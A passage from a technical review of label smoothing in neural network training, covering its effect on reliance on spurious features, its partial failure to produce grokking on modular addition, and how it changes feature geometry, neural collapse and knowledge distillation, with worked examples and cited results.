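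The theory also covers only linear classifiers on fixed features. In a deep network, the loss changes the features during training as well as the last layer, and Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi call this the main open problem. The sample threshold probably matters little for the last layer of a large image classifier. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so there are more than 600 images per feature, well above both thresholds. The halved threshold is more relevant to a classifier trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples on top of a frozen network, as in their ResNet-18 test.

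## Can smoothing make a model rely on the wrong feature?

Logit clustering favours features that take nearly the same value on every example of a class. Beck and colleagues found that this helps when the other features are noise. But such a feature can also be the wrong one, such as a logo that appears on every training picture of a horse.

Four points are enough to show both outcomes. The positive examples are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 5), and the negative examples are (−0.1, −1) and (−0.1, −5). Either feature separates the classes by itself. The first is small but constant within each class, while the second is larger and varies.

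The maximum-margin weights are about (0.10, 0.99), so one-hot training relies almost entirely on the second feature. Smoothing with α = 0.1 has a target logit of log 19, or 2.94, for both positive examples:

$$0.1\,w_1 + w_2 = 2.94, \qquad 0.1\,w_1 + 5\,w_2 = 2.94$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂ = 0, and then w₁ = 29.4. The smoothed classifier does not use the second feature, and this holds for any α between 0 and 1, because α changes only the target. This table gives the logits of the two positive examples. A logit above zero means the classifier is correct.

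| Condition at test time | Maximum-margin logits | Smoothed logits, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0 and 5.0 | 2.94 and 2.94 |
| First feature becomes 0 | 0.99 and 4.95 | 0 and 0 |
| Second feature changes sign | −0.98 and −4.94 | 2.94 and 2.94 |

If the first feature vanishes, the maximum-margin classifier still classifies every point correctly, while the smoothed one does no better than chance. But if the second feature was noise that matched the labels by coincidence, its sign on new examples is random, so the maximum-margin classifier is right half the time and the smoothed one is always right.

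The smoothed solution needs a weight vector about 30 times longer than the maximum-margin one, which makes it sensitive to weight decay. Adding a penalty of 0.0005 times the squared length of w to the smoothed loss moves the best weights to about (6.5, 0.67). The second feature then supplies half of the logit for the points nearest the boundary.

### The minimum-variance theorems

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove a general version of this for two-class linear classifiers. They divide the input coordinates into a low-variance group L and a high-variance group H, with weights $w_L$ and $w_H$.

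Their result for one-hot labels assumes that H separates the classes better. For every unit vector u in L, there must be a unit vector v in H that gives a larger signed score, y(v·x) > y(u·x), on almost every example. The four points meet this condition, since the second feature gives signed scores of 1 and 5 and the first gives 0.1. The weights that minimize the one-hot loss with any positive weight decay then satisfy

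$$\|w_H\|^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

The maximum-margin solution satisfies the same inequality. If w put more weight on L than on H, evening out the two weights would raise every example's score without lengthening w, so the original w could not have had the maximum margin. In the four-point example, H accounts for 99% of the squared length of w.

The theorem for label smoothing doesn't need H to be more or less separable than L. It assumes that the signed inputs have a nonzero mean in L and some minimum variance in every direction of H. Let $\Sigma_L$ be the covariance of the signed inputs in L. For every α strictly between 0 and 1, the weights that minimize the smoothed loss satisfy

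$$\|w_H\| < O\big(\|\Sigma_L\|\big)$$

As the low-variance feature becomes constant within each class, the weight on the other feature shrinks to zero, no matter how well that other feature separates the classes.

Like the proof that leads to Fisher's discriminant, this one uses the convexity of the loss, which means that any spread in the logits raises the loss. Weights on L alone can put the average logit exactly on target with very little variance, while any weight on H adds variance and therefore loss. The steps of this proof actually give a bound proportional to the square root of $\|\Sigma_L\|$, which is the correct rate when the noise in the two groups is correlated. The bound goes to zero at either rate.

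The theorem describes a limit. Before that limit, a feature's influence depends on its spread relative to its mean, the ratio that Fisher's discriminant minimizes. When features are independent, each one's share of the average logit is proportional to (mean/standard deviation)². If the first feature in the example had a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, it would still supply 92% of the average logit.

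For any model, including a deep network, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker statement about outputs. Let g(x) be the model's vector of predicted probabilities and $\pi_y$ the share of examples in class y. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(g) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\min} + C \sum_{y=1}^{K} \pi_y\, \mathrm{Var}\big(g(x) \mid y\big)$$

with a constant C above zero. The smoothed loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at least a multiple of the variance of the outputs within each class, so training has to make those outputs nearly constant.

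This inequality also holds for one-hot training (α = 0), so it doesn't distinguish smoothing from it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the distance between two distributions, gives C = 1 in both cases. The two differ in how much uneven logits raise the loss. With one-hot labels, logits of 10 and 50 give probabilities that differ by 0.00005, so uneven logits add almost nothing to the loss. With α = 0.1, the average loss at those two logits is 1.3 above its minimum. The inequality also doesn't determine which feature a network uses to make its outputs constant.

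### One marked pixel

Chidambaram and Ge tested the linear theorem on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 (airplanes and automobiles, 10,000 training images) and CIFAR-100 (apples and aquarium fish, 1,000 training images). After standardizing the images, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to +0.1 in the training images of one class and −0.1 in those of the other. They left the test images unchanged, so a model that relied on that pixel would fail on them.

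They trained logistic regression models for 100 epochs, five times at each setting. They tried 20 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 0.75 and 20 weight decay strengths from 0 to 0.1. They also tested Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They prove the same theorem for Mixup as for label smoothing. The smoothed and Mixup models had high test error at every setting, while every positive weight decay gave a much lower error.

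Both ranges start at zero, and results improved only with weight decay above zero, so plain one-hot training, where both are zero, apparently failed too. The experiment shows that weight decay protects against this shortcut and that smoothing can't replace it, but not that adding smoothing makes a model worse.

The optimizer may also explain part of the failure. Chidambaram and Ge report the same results with marks as faint as 0.00001. At that size, a classifier that used only the mark would need a weight of about 294,000 to reach the target logit at α = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 2,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.005. That can move a weight by roughly 10, which is far too little to reach the minimum in the theorem.

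Adam takes large steps even when gradients are tiny, so it steadily raises the weight on the marked value, even if the mark is too faint to affect the training logits. In the unchanged test images, that value is an ordinary pixel with a typical size of about 1, so a weight of 10 on it can overwhelm the rest of the image. Weight decay stops this growth because its pull soon exceeds the tiny gradient from a faint mark. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent, or training until the loss reached its minimum, would separate the loss's effect from Adam's.

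### Coloured backgrounds in MNIST

The second experiment used a shortcut closer to those in real datasets. Chidambaram and Ge gave the background of each MNIST digit a colour that depended on its class, and shuffled the colours among the classes for the test set. They kept the colours very dark, with values of at most 16 out of 255. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on these images for 20 epochs, using the same ranges of α and weight decay.

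Test error was again high for smoothing and Mixup at every setting, and much lower for every positive weight decay. Smoothing also fails with colours brighter than the dark ones used in this experiment, but weight decay succeeds only if the background is fainter than the digit, because using the background then takes larger weights. With a bright background, the one-hot theorem's condition no longer holds, and weight decay does not favour the digit.

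This experiment is evidence that the effect extends beyond linear models, which the theorems don't establish. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that their results for general models bound the loss but don't describe training, and that their experiments are small. They also varied one method at a time, whereas many training recipes combine smoothing with weight decay. In the four-point example, a weak weight decay was enough to bring the second feature back.

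### Shortcuts with exceptions

In both experiments the shortcut matched the label on every training image. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions, such as a waterbird photographed on land, and each exception increases the spread of the logits.

Suppose a real feature has a signed mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it gives 97.7% accuracy by itself. A shortcut takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the label on most examples. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier, with unlimited data, on examples where the shortcut contradicts the label.

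| Share of examples where the shortcut matches the label | One-hot labels | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 80% | 3% |

With one-hot labels, the classifier learns weights that reproduce the true odds. The shortcut agrees with the label 99% of the time, so it adds or subtracts log 99, or 4.6, which is less than the real feature's average contribution of 8. Smoothing pulls the logits towards 2.94 and penalizes their spread. Because the shortcut's contribution varies less than the real feature's, the classifier then gets about two thirds of the average logit from the shortcut, and examples that contradict the shortcut get a negative logit. This happens because a linear classifier can't fit the smoothed probabilities exactly. A model flexible enough to fit them would avoid the problem.

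The result reverses if the real feature has no noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used data with a real feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that is ten times larger but matches the label only 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained with one-hot labels on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut usually contradicted the label.

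Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies on the shortcut. Because the shortcut feature is large, the solution needs little weight to use it, and it uses noise to fit the examples the shortcut gets wrong. They also prove that with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin puts all its weight on the real feature. Smoothing favors equal margins, so here it would lead the model to use the real feature for the same reason that it led the model to use the marked pixel.

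They then used three datasets with natural shortcuts to test four losses that discourage large margins. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. One of the losses adds a penalty on the squared logit, as Beck and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | One-hot labels | Squared-logit penalty |
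|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water bird | background | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic group | 60.1% | 69.9% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the penalty had separate settings for each class. But the gains are large, and they remained between 7 and 13 points when Puli and colleagues tuned the models without knowing the groups. They did not test label smoothing, which penalizes large logits less strongly than a squared penalty does and so may produce smaller gains.

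### Larger tests from 2025 and 2026

The preference for steady features can help or hurt on real data, depending on which features are the shortcuts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* using whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. On whitened data, the maximum-margin solution minimizes the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. For the four points above, that gives weights of (10, 0), the same direction as smoothing.

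Without whitening, both the maximum-margin solution and weight decay favour high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and fitted linear classifiers to their last-layer features. Whitening those features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA, but it made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. They suggest this is because shortcuts need not be high-variance features, and because negation words may carry some real information. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut seems to be the high-variance feature, the opposite of Chidambaram and Ge's construction.

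Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with either one-hot or smoothed labels, then tested it on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. The error was 25.1% with one-hot labels and 25.3% with smoothing, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They used smoothing strengths of 0.005 to 0.079, all below the usual 0.1.

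In a second test, they trained a model of human preferences on conversations about helpfulness and tested it on conversations about harm. Smoothing lowered the error from 49.0% to 48.0%, still close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither test includes a known shortcut. Their Waterbirds experiments would have been the closest to a natural test of Chidambaram and Ge's claim, but those experiments did not include smoothing.

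*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) tests how smoothing affects a model's use of irrelevant detail by scattering strokes from other digits around MNIST digits and mapping which pixels influenced the prediction. Smoothed models ignored the clutter for every digit except 1. A straight stroke in the clutter looks like a 1, so for that digit the models seemed to check the whole image for curves, more so with smoothing than without. The maps cover only 20 images in each of three runs, so they illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

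A large learning rate can also make a network rely less on shortcuts, as Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found across several image datasets and architectures in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Networks usually learn the shortcut first. With a large learning rate, the logits then grow quickly, so the network makes very confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails. These mistakes dominate the gradient and push the network to rely on the shortcut less.

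Fast logit growth is therefore useful early in training, at least if the shortcut has exceptions, because confident mistakes on those exceptions push the model away from the shortcut. Smoothing could weaken this correction by keeping the mistakes less confident. It could also strengthen the correction, because examples that fit the shortcut stop contributing gradient once they reach the smoothed target. Barsbey and colleagues compared large learning rates with weight penalties, batch size, momentum and two other training methods, but not with label smoothing.

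## Why did smoothing fall short of full generalization on modular addition?

Prieto and colleagues expected any method that prevents softmax collapse to let a network generalize. Label smoothing prevented the collapse, and test accuracy rose, but the network never generalized fully. They attribute this to "another inductive bias" that comes with smoothing, but don't say what the bias is. They describe the network's behaviour as qualitatively different from that of a network trained with StableMax, their slower-growing replacement for softmax.

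The evidence is one appendix paragraph and one plot comparing smoothing, StableMax and a high softmax temperature over about 70,000 epochs. The appendix gives no smoothing strength, task, network or final accuracy for these runs. The main script in the released code, which xatxx copied in *grokking* for a master's thesis, covers four of the paper's main figures but not this one. The runs most likely used the set-up of the paper's main experiments on addition modulo 113, where the logit gap that smoothing targets at α = 0.1 is 6.9.

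The temperature run divided the logits by 100,000 before the softmax, which raised the raw logit gap needed for collapse in 32-bit arithmetic from about 16 to about 1.6 million. But the loss still has no minimum at finite weights, so the logits kept growing and the temperature only delayed the collapse. In a network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, making the weights 46 times larger cancels the factor of 100,000.

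Truong found that much smaller temperatures shortened the grokking delay, but those networks had a fixed weight norm, so they couldn't offset the temperature by growing their weights. Prieto and colleagues multiplied the logits of networks with two hidden layers and no weight decay by constants from 0.01 to 1.5, and none of these constants made the networks grok.

### Memorizing the training pairs exactly

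Smoothing may have fallen short because the network fit the training pairs exactly and then stopped learning. Once every training pair reaches its target logit gap, the gradient of the smoothed loss is zero, and without weight decay the network stops changing, even if it still gets test pairs wrong. Training with StableMax has no such stopping point. This explanation is an inference that Prieto and colleagues did not test.

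The network in the paper's main experiments has about 108,000 weights but trains on only about 5,100 pairs. In the linear theory of Beck and colleagues, a logit penalty fails in a similar way when there are more dimensions than examples.

Comparing the number of weights with the number of training pairs makes memorization look too easy, though. Each pair has 112 logit gaps, so making every gap match its target imposes about 572,000 conditions, five times the number of weights. These conditions overlap heavily because there are only 113 different target vectors. The network can satisfy all of them if its last hidden layer gives the same features to the 45 or so training pairs that share an answer. If it does, the training loss would settle at its floor, which is 0.79 for 113 classes and α = 0.1.

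Networks can fit the training data for modular addition without learning the operation. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80% of all pairs, with random labels on a tenth of them. Without weight decay, the network fit every training pair, including the mislabelled ones, and got none of the test pairs right. A weight decay of 0.0001 raised test accuracy to almost 100%. These runs used one-hot labels, so they show only that memorizing solutions exist and are easy to reach.

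Smoothing may also have kept the network in the kernel regime, the early phase of training in which the weights have moved so little that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that in this regime no model that treats all the numbers alike can reach a small error on modular addition unless it sees some fixed fraction of all pairs, however large the modulus. In their experiments, networks left the regime only after they had fit the training data. With one-hot labels, some gradient remains after that point and can carry the network out of the regime. With smoothed labels, the network could reach its targets while still in the regime and stay there.

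Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks with quadratic activations generalize from far fewer pairs if they fit the training data exactly and their largest weight stays bounded. A small penalty on the largest weight is enough for gradient descent to find such networks. Smoothing has no comparable effect, because its loss is the same for every network that puts all the training logits on target, however large the weights.

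Adam can also stop learning slightly before the gradient reaches zero. Prieto and colleagues found that grokking sometimes stopped before softmax collapse because ε, the constant added to Adam's divisor, was too large. The same problem would affect label smoothing when predictions are close to the smoothed targets, because the gradients there are small.

The nearest thing to a test of this explanation is training with squared error, which also gives every logit a finite target, here 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Prieto and colleagues trained networks with squared error and no regularization. Networks with one hidden layer generalized, but those with two did not, at any of four logit scales from 0.1 to 2. The smoothed network's failure fits this pattern if it had two hidden layers. Its partial success fits less well, and would have to come from whatever the network learned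 before it reached its targets.

### Why the linear model can still grok

In the linear model of Beck and colleagues, a weak logit penalty produces grokking, which seems to contradict the result on modular addition, but this happens only when there are more examples than dimensions. The classifier can then use noise to memorize the training set but not to put every example exactly on target, so a gradient remains and slowly moves it to the general solution.

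A network that can put every training logit on target by memorizing has no such gradient left. No simple ratio of examples to dimensions determines whether a deep network can do this, because its features change during training and it has less freedom to fit the data than its number of weights suggests. The linear model also starts with a feature that encodes the answer, whereas a network has to learn one for modular addition.

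### Cosine waves and unequal wrong answers

The second possible cause, also an inference, is that smoothing conflicts with the way networks solve modular addition. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered that solution in 2023 from a small transformer. The network represents each number as positions on a few circles, uses trigonometric identities to add the angles, and gives each candidate answer k the logit

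$$z_k = \sum_{f} w_f \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(a+b-k)}{113}\right)$$

Each frequency f contributes one wave with weight $w_f$. For the correct answer k, a + b − k is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines take different values and partly cancel. There are 56 different frequencies, because f and 113 − f give the same wave.

A single wave is enough to get every answer right, since only the correct answer has a cosine of exactly 1, but the two closest wrong answers are just 0.0015 lower. One-hot training can widen the resulting logit gap without limit by increasing the wave's weight. Under smoothing at α = 0.1, a single wave can't get the loss below about 3.5, compared with 4.7 for uniform guessing and the floor of 0.79.

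With more waves, the logits of the wrong answers are closer to equal. The next table shows this for waves of equal weight, and its values don't depend on which frequencies the network uses. The last column uses logits rescaled so that the correct answer's logit is on average 6.9 above the wrong ones.

| Number of waves | Correct logit | Average wrong logit | Standard deviation of wrong logits | The same, at an average gap of 6.9 |
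|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.04 | 1.52 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.09 | 2.04 | 1.4 |
| 28 | 28 | −0.25 | 2.66 | 0.7 |
| 56 | 56 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With all 56 frequencies, every wrong answer gets a logit of exactly −1/2 and the right one gets 56. Multiplying these logits by 0.12 gives every gap between the right and wrong answers its target size, so there is a solution that generalizes and minimizes the smoothed loss. That solution requires all the frequencies, but trained networks settle on a few. In a network that generalized with StableMax and no weight decay, Prieto and colleagues found that the output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, though they call this check very superficial.

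Wang and colleagues explain why so few frequencies survive. When the initial weights are small, the frequencies inside a hidden unit at first grow almost independently. Each layer's component at a given frequency grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two layers' components, so a frequency with a head start grows faster and faster. The first to grow large becomes the unit's dominant frequency, and weight decay removes units in which none grows large in time.

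Smoothing barely affects this competition between frequencies. At the start of training, every answer has a predicted probability of about 1/113, so the smoothed gradient is almost exactly 1 − α times the one-hot gradient. With α = 0.1, the same frequencies grow about 10% more slowly. The pull towards equal wrong logits becomes important only later, when the network may already be using just a few frequencies. If it switched to all 56, each frequency would have fewer than four of the 200 units in each hidden layer. It would be easier to lower the loss by evening out the wrong logits on the training pairs with corrections specific to those pairs. On unseen pairs, these corrections would act as noise and could push a wrong answer with a nearly equal logit above the correct one.

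The pull toward equal wrong logits is weak, though. Near the target, a standard deviation of 1 among them adds only about 0.05 to the smoothed loss. The loss also requires them to be equal only on average over the training pairs, and a network with slightly unequal wrong logits still gives the right answer. The results with squared error also count against this explanation, because that loss gives all the wrong answers the same target too, yet networks with one hidden layer generalized.

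### Grokking with a penalty on the logit norm

In the same paper, Prieto and colleagues added the norm of the logits to the one-hot loss, with no other regularization, and this network did grok. The plot of its training and test losses covers about 4,000 epochs, compared with about 80,000 for the StableMax run next to it.

This result is a problem for both explanations. A norm penalty also gives every example a finite target, so a network could memorize its way there. And because the penalty treats all wrong answers alike, its target also has equal wrong logits. In fact it pulls unequal wrong logits together harder than smoothing does. Suppose the penalty is β times the sum of the squared logits. At the target, each wrong logit is −g/113, where g is the target gap, and the gradient is zero only if each wrong answer's probability p equals 2βg/113. The curvature of the loss, which measures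 how strongly it resists small differences among the wrong logits, is then

$$p + 2\beta = p\left(1 + \frac{113}{g}\right)$$

With smoothing it is only p. At a gap of 6.9, the norm penalty therefore resists unequal wrong logits about 17 times as strongly as smoothing does, and the factor is the same if the penalty uses the norm instead of its square. If the pull towards equal wrong logits were what kept the smoothed network from generalizing fully, the norm penalty should have done worse than smoothing, unless it was weak enough for its target gap to be above about 9.6. Prieto and colleagues don't give the penalty's strength.

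As an explanation, exact memorization holds up better in this comparison. If memorization only gets close to the targets, the remaining differences among the wrong logits add more to the loss under the norm penalty than under smoothing. The resulting stronger gradient might be enough to move the network on to the general rule. The norm penalty is also closer than smoothing to the squared penalty in Beck and colleagues' simulations. But without a figure for either regularizer's strength, a badly chosen α could explain the difference just as well.

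### Later evidence and a deciding experiment

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment on loss spikes by Liu and colleagues, who also trained for a long time without weight decay. Smoothing removed the spikes caused by rounding errors but introduced a different kind. With one-hot labels, the loss flattens as the logits grow, so large steps eventually become safe, whereas smoothed labels keep the loss curved. At α = 0.1 with 113 classes, the curvature along the logit gap is 0.089 where the prediction matches the smoothed target, about 7,000 times the one-hot value at a gap of 16. Training then reaches the edge of stability, where the steps are about as large as the curvature allows and the loss can jump.

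Liu and colleagues discuss how smoothing affects stability, not test accuracy, but their result suggests a third possible cause. Repeated jumps in training loss could keep a smoothed network from settling on the general rule. They could also help it generalize by pushing it out of an exact memorizing fit, as the rounding spikes seemed to do on division modulo 97. A plot of the smoothed network's training loss would show whether it had any jumps.

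Barron and colleagues did not test smoothing, but some of their networks also fell short of full generalization. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks trained with StableMax averaged 95% to 97% test accuracy, while networks trained with an accurately computed softmax loss averaged 99% to 100%. Without weight decay, their corrected loss removed the collapse but reached only 85% on a harder task. Some of the smoothed network's shortfall may therefore come from training without weight decay rather than from the labels.

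One could separate exact memorization from the conflict with cosine waves by taking a network that already generalizes, such as one trained with StableMax, and continuing to train it on smoothed labels without weight decay. If memorization was the problem, test accuracy should stay near 100%, because this network can move to the target gap without giving up the general rule. If the conflict was the problem, test accuracy should fall, or the output weights should spread over many more frequencies. The continued training would need small steps to avoid the spikes that Liu and colleagues saw.

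Another test would replace the uniform share of the label with probabilities from a cosine solution, which keeps the finite target but allows unequal wrong logits. However, these labels would also give the network information about how the wrong answers relate to the right one, and it might generalize for that reason alone.

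## How does smoothing change a deep network's features?

Label smoothing pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards equal values, which also changes the network's features, the numbers its second-to-last layer computes for each input. Smoothing packs the features of each class into a tighter cluster and spaces the clusters more evenly. This makes the training classes easier to tell apart but discards details about individual inputs, which matter when people reuse the network for another task.

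### Distances to class templates

Write h for an input's features and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class k. Leaving out the bias term, the logit $z_k$ is the dot product of the two. Müller and colleagues treat $w_k$ as a template for the class and relate the logit to a distance:

$$\|h - w_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2z_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, and $\|w_k\|^2$ is usually about the same, so a larger logit means a shorter distance to that template. For the correct class y and a wrong class j,

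$$\|h - w_j\|^2 - \|h - w_y\|^2 \approx 2\,(z_y - z_j)$$

When all of an example's logit gaps equal the target gap, its features are closest to the template of its own class and equally far from all the others. At α = 0.1, the squared distance to each of the other templates is larger by 9.0 for ten classes and 18.2 for a thousand. One-hot labels encourage large gaps but not equal ones, so a poodle's features can be much closer to the template of another dog breed than to that of a fish.

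The K − 1 logit gaps determine the features in only K − 1 directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its features can vary in more than a thousand other directions without changing any logit, and the smoothed loss doesn't limit this variation. Translation models have more classes than features. The one Müller and colleagues trained has about 30,000 tokens and only 512 features, so its templates can't all be equally far apart.

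### Triangles and an arc

Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the features of their images onto the plane through the three classes' templates. For airplanes, automobiles and birds from CIFAR-10, a network trained on one-hot labels produced broad clusters. Smoothing with α = 0.1 made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. The same happened with a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and an Inception network on ImageNet. The clusters were looser on validation images. In CIFAR-100, for example, one class spread from its corner towards the centre.

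An image's position in this plane depends only on the differences between its logits for the three classes. The triangles therefore follow almost directly from the smoothed loss, and we can learn little from them about the rest of the feature vector.

The most informative plot combined two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, with the tench, a fish. With one-hot labels, the two poodle clusters lay close together and blended gradually into the tench cluster, so some poodles were more tench-like than others. With smoothing, the network still confused the two breeds, even on training images, but it kept every poodle about equally far from the tench template, so the poodles lay along an arc. The features no longer showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench.

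### Distillation from a smoothed teacher

Distillation depends on this kind of detail because the student learns which other classes each training image resembles from the teacher's probabilities for them. Müller and colleagues found the problem while trying to replicate an early distillation result on MNIST. Their teacher, trained with one-hot labels and dropout (which switches off random units during training), had a test error of 0.67%, and its smaller student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% (8 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits), but the student's rose to 0.91% (17 more). Because the teacher also lost dropout, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

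They then distilled a ResNet into an AlexNet, an older, simpler image network, on CIFAR-10. Smoothing improved the teacher at every strength up to α = 0.6. Students did better than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels when their teacher was trained on one-hot labels, but no better, and sometimes worse, when their teacher was trained with smoothing.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information a network's logits carry about which training image it received, using the difference between the airplane and dog logits for 600 images of those two classes. The measure would be log 600 (6.4) if every image had its own distinct value, and log 2 (0.69) if the difference identified only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell slowly towards log 2, especially with smoothing.

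Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the conclusion that smoothing undermines distillation. They agreed that smoothing erases detail, but argued that losing it matters only between classes that are easy to tell apart, such as poodles and tench. They found that smoothing moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which should help a student network with the hardest distinctions.

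One measure of the erasure is the drop in the variance of the teacher's probabilities within each class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311. In a longer training run, smoothing lowered it by 0.013, while CutMix, a common data augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, lowered it by 0.022.

Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The table gives top-1 accuracy, averaged over three runs. The bird dataset is CUB.

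| Dataset | Labels for the teacher | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One-hot | 76.1% | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed | 76.1% | 71.8% | 77.1% |
| Birds | One-hot | 79.9% | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Birds | Smoothed | 81.5% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

On the bird photographs, the students improved slightly less than the teacher did, so the teacher's improvement may fully explain theirs. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence because the two teachers were equally accurate, yet the one trained with smoothing produced better students.

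*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) traced the disagreement to the distillation temperature T. Distillation divides the teacher's and student's logits by T before the softmax, so a higher T gives the wrong classes more weight. At T = 1, students of a smoothed teacher inherited its wider separation between similar classes. At higher temperatures, the students' features for each class drifted towards those of similar classes, which cancelled the benefit. The paper tested this on ImageNet, bird photographs and translation, and recommends T = 1 with a smoothed teacher.

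This fits the MNIST result, because there the student matched the teacher's logits with a squared error, which is equivalent to a high temperature. It doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, where the smoothed teachers already used T = 1. The comparisons also differed, because Shen and colleagues used T = 1 for both kinds of teacher, whereas Müller and colleagues let the one-hot teachers use temperatures up to 16. A smoothed teacher can be better than a one-hot teacher when both use T = 1 but worse when the one-hot teacher uses its best temperature.

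### Faster and stronger neural collapse

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) examined the whole feature vector using three measures of neural collapse, each equal to zero when the collapse is complete.

NC1 compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between classes. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the features around their own class mean and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means. With † for the pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists for $\Sigma_B$,

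$$NC_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

NC2 measures how far the classes are from a perfectly symmetric arrangement, in which the class directions have equal lengths and every pair forms the same angle, as wide as possible. That angle is 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten. With the templates as the columns of W and the centred class means as the columns of $\bar H$,

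$$NC_2 = \left\| \frac{W^\top \bar H}{\|W^\top \bar H\|_F} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big) \right\|_F$$

NC3 is the distance between W and $\bar H$ after scaling both to length 1, so it is zero when each template points in the same direction as its class mean.

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small images in ten classes. They trained for 800 epochs without data augmentation, using either one-hot labels or α = 0.05. With smoothing, training and test error fell faster and test error ended lower. NC1 and NC2 also fell faster and further, while NC3 was low in both cases. At the same level of NC1, NC2 was lower with smoothing, so equally tight classes were arranged more symmetrically.

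They attribute the symmetry to how each loss treats the wrong classes. If the correct class has probability 0.91, the one-hot loss doesn't depend on how the network divides the other 0.09, but the smoothed loss is lowest when the split is even. With ten classes and α = 0.1, giving one wrong class 0.05 and the other eight 0.005 each raises the smoothed loss by 0.04 over an even split. If each class's examples have equal wrong logits, and weight decay keeps the templates and features short, the class directions have to form the symmetric arrangement.

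But one-hot training with weight decay is heading for the same arrangement. Guo and colleagues show this in a simplified model that treats each example's features as free variables and penalizes their size along with the size of the templates. For balanced classes, the lowest loss has the same symmetric form with or without smoothing, and the logit gap is

$$g = \log\left(\frac{K}{\alpha + \sqrt{KN}\,\lambda} - K + 1\right)$$

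where N is the number of training examples and λ is the geometric mean of the two penalty strengths. With λ = 0 this is the target gap. Since α and the penalty enter only as a sum, weight decay in this model limits the logits as a further dose of smoothing would. Smoothing therefore changes the scale of the final solution and the speed of getting there, but not its shape.

To explain the faster convergence, they compare condition numbers at the minimum. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, and gradient descent converges faster when it is small. They prove that smoothing lowers it, both for the templates with the features held fixed and for the features with the templates held fixed. The theorem applies only near the minimum, so it can't explain faster progress early in training.

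The degree of collapse also depends on α. NC1 and NC2, which are higher when there is less collapse, were highest at very small and very large α, as was test error. All three changed little for α between 0.02 and 0.8.

An even arrangement may suit unbalanced data less well. Shen and colleagues found that smoothing lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.0% to 40.0% on a version of ImageNet with many images of some classes and few of others. But Zhou and colleagues report that adding smoothing to a loss designed for hard examples raised accuracy on an unbalanced CIFAR-10 from 76.8% to 80.5%.

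### Transfer to new tasks

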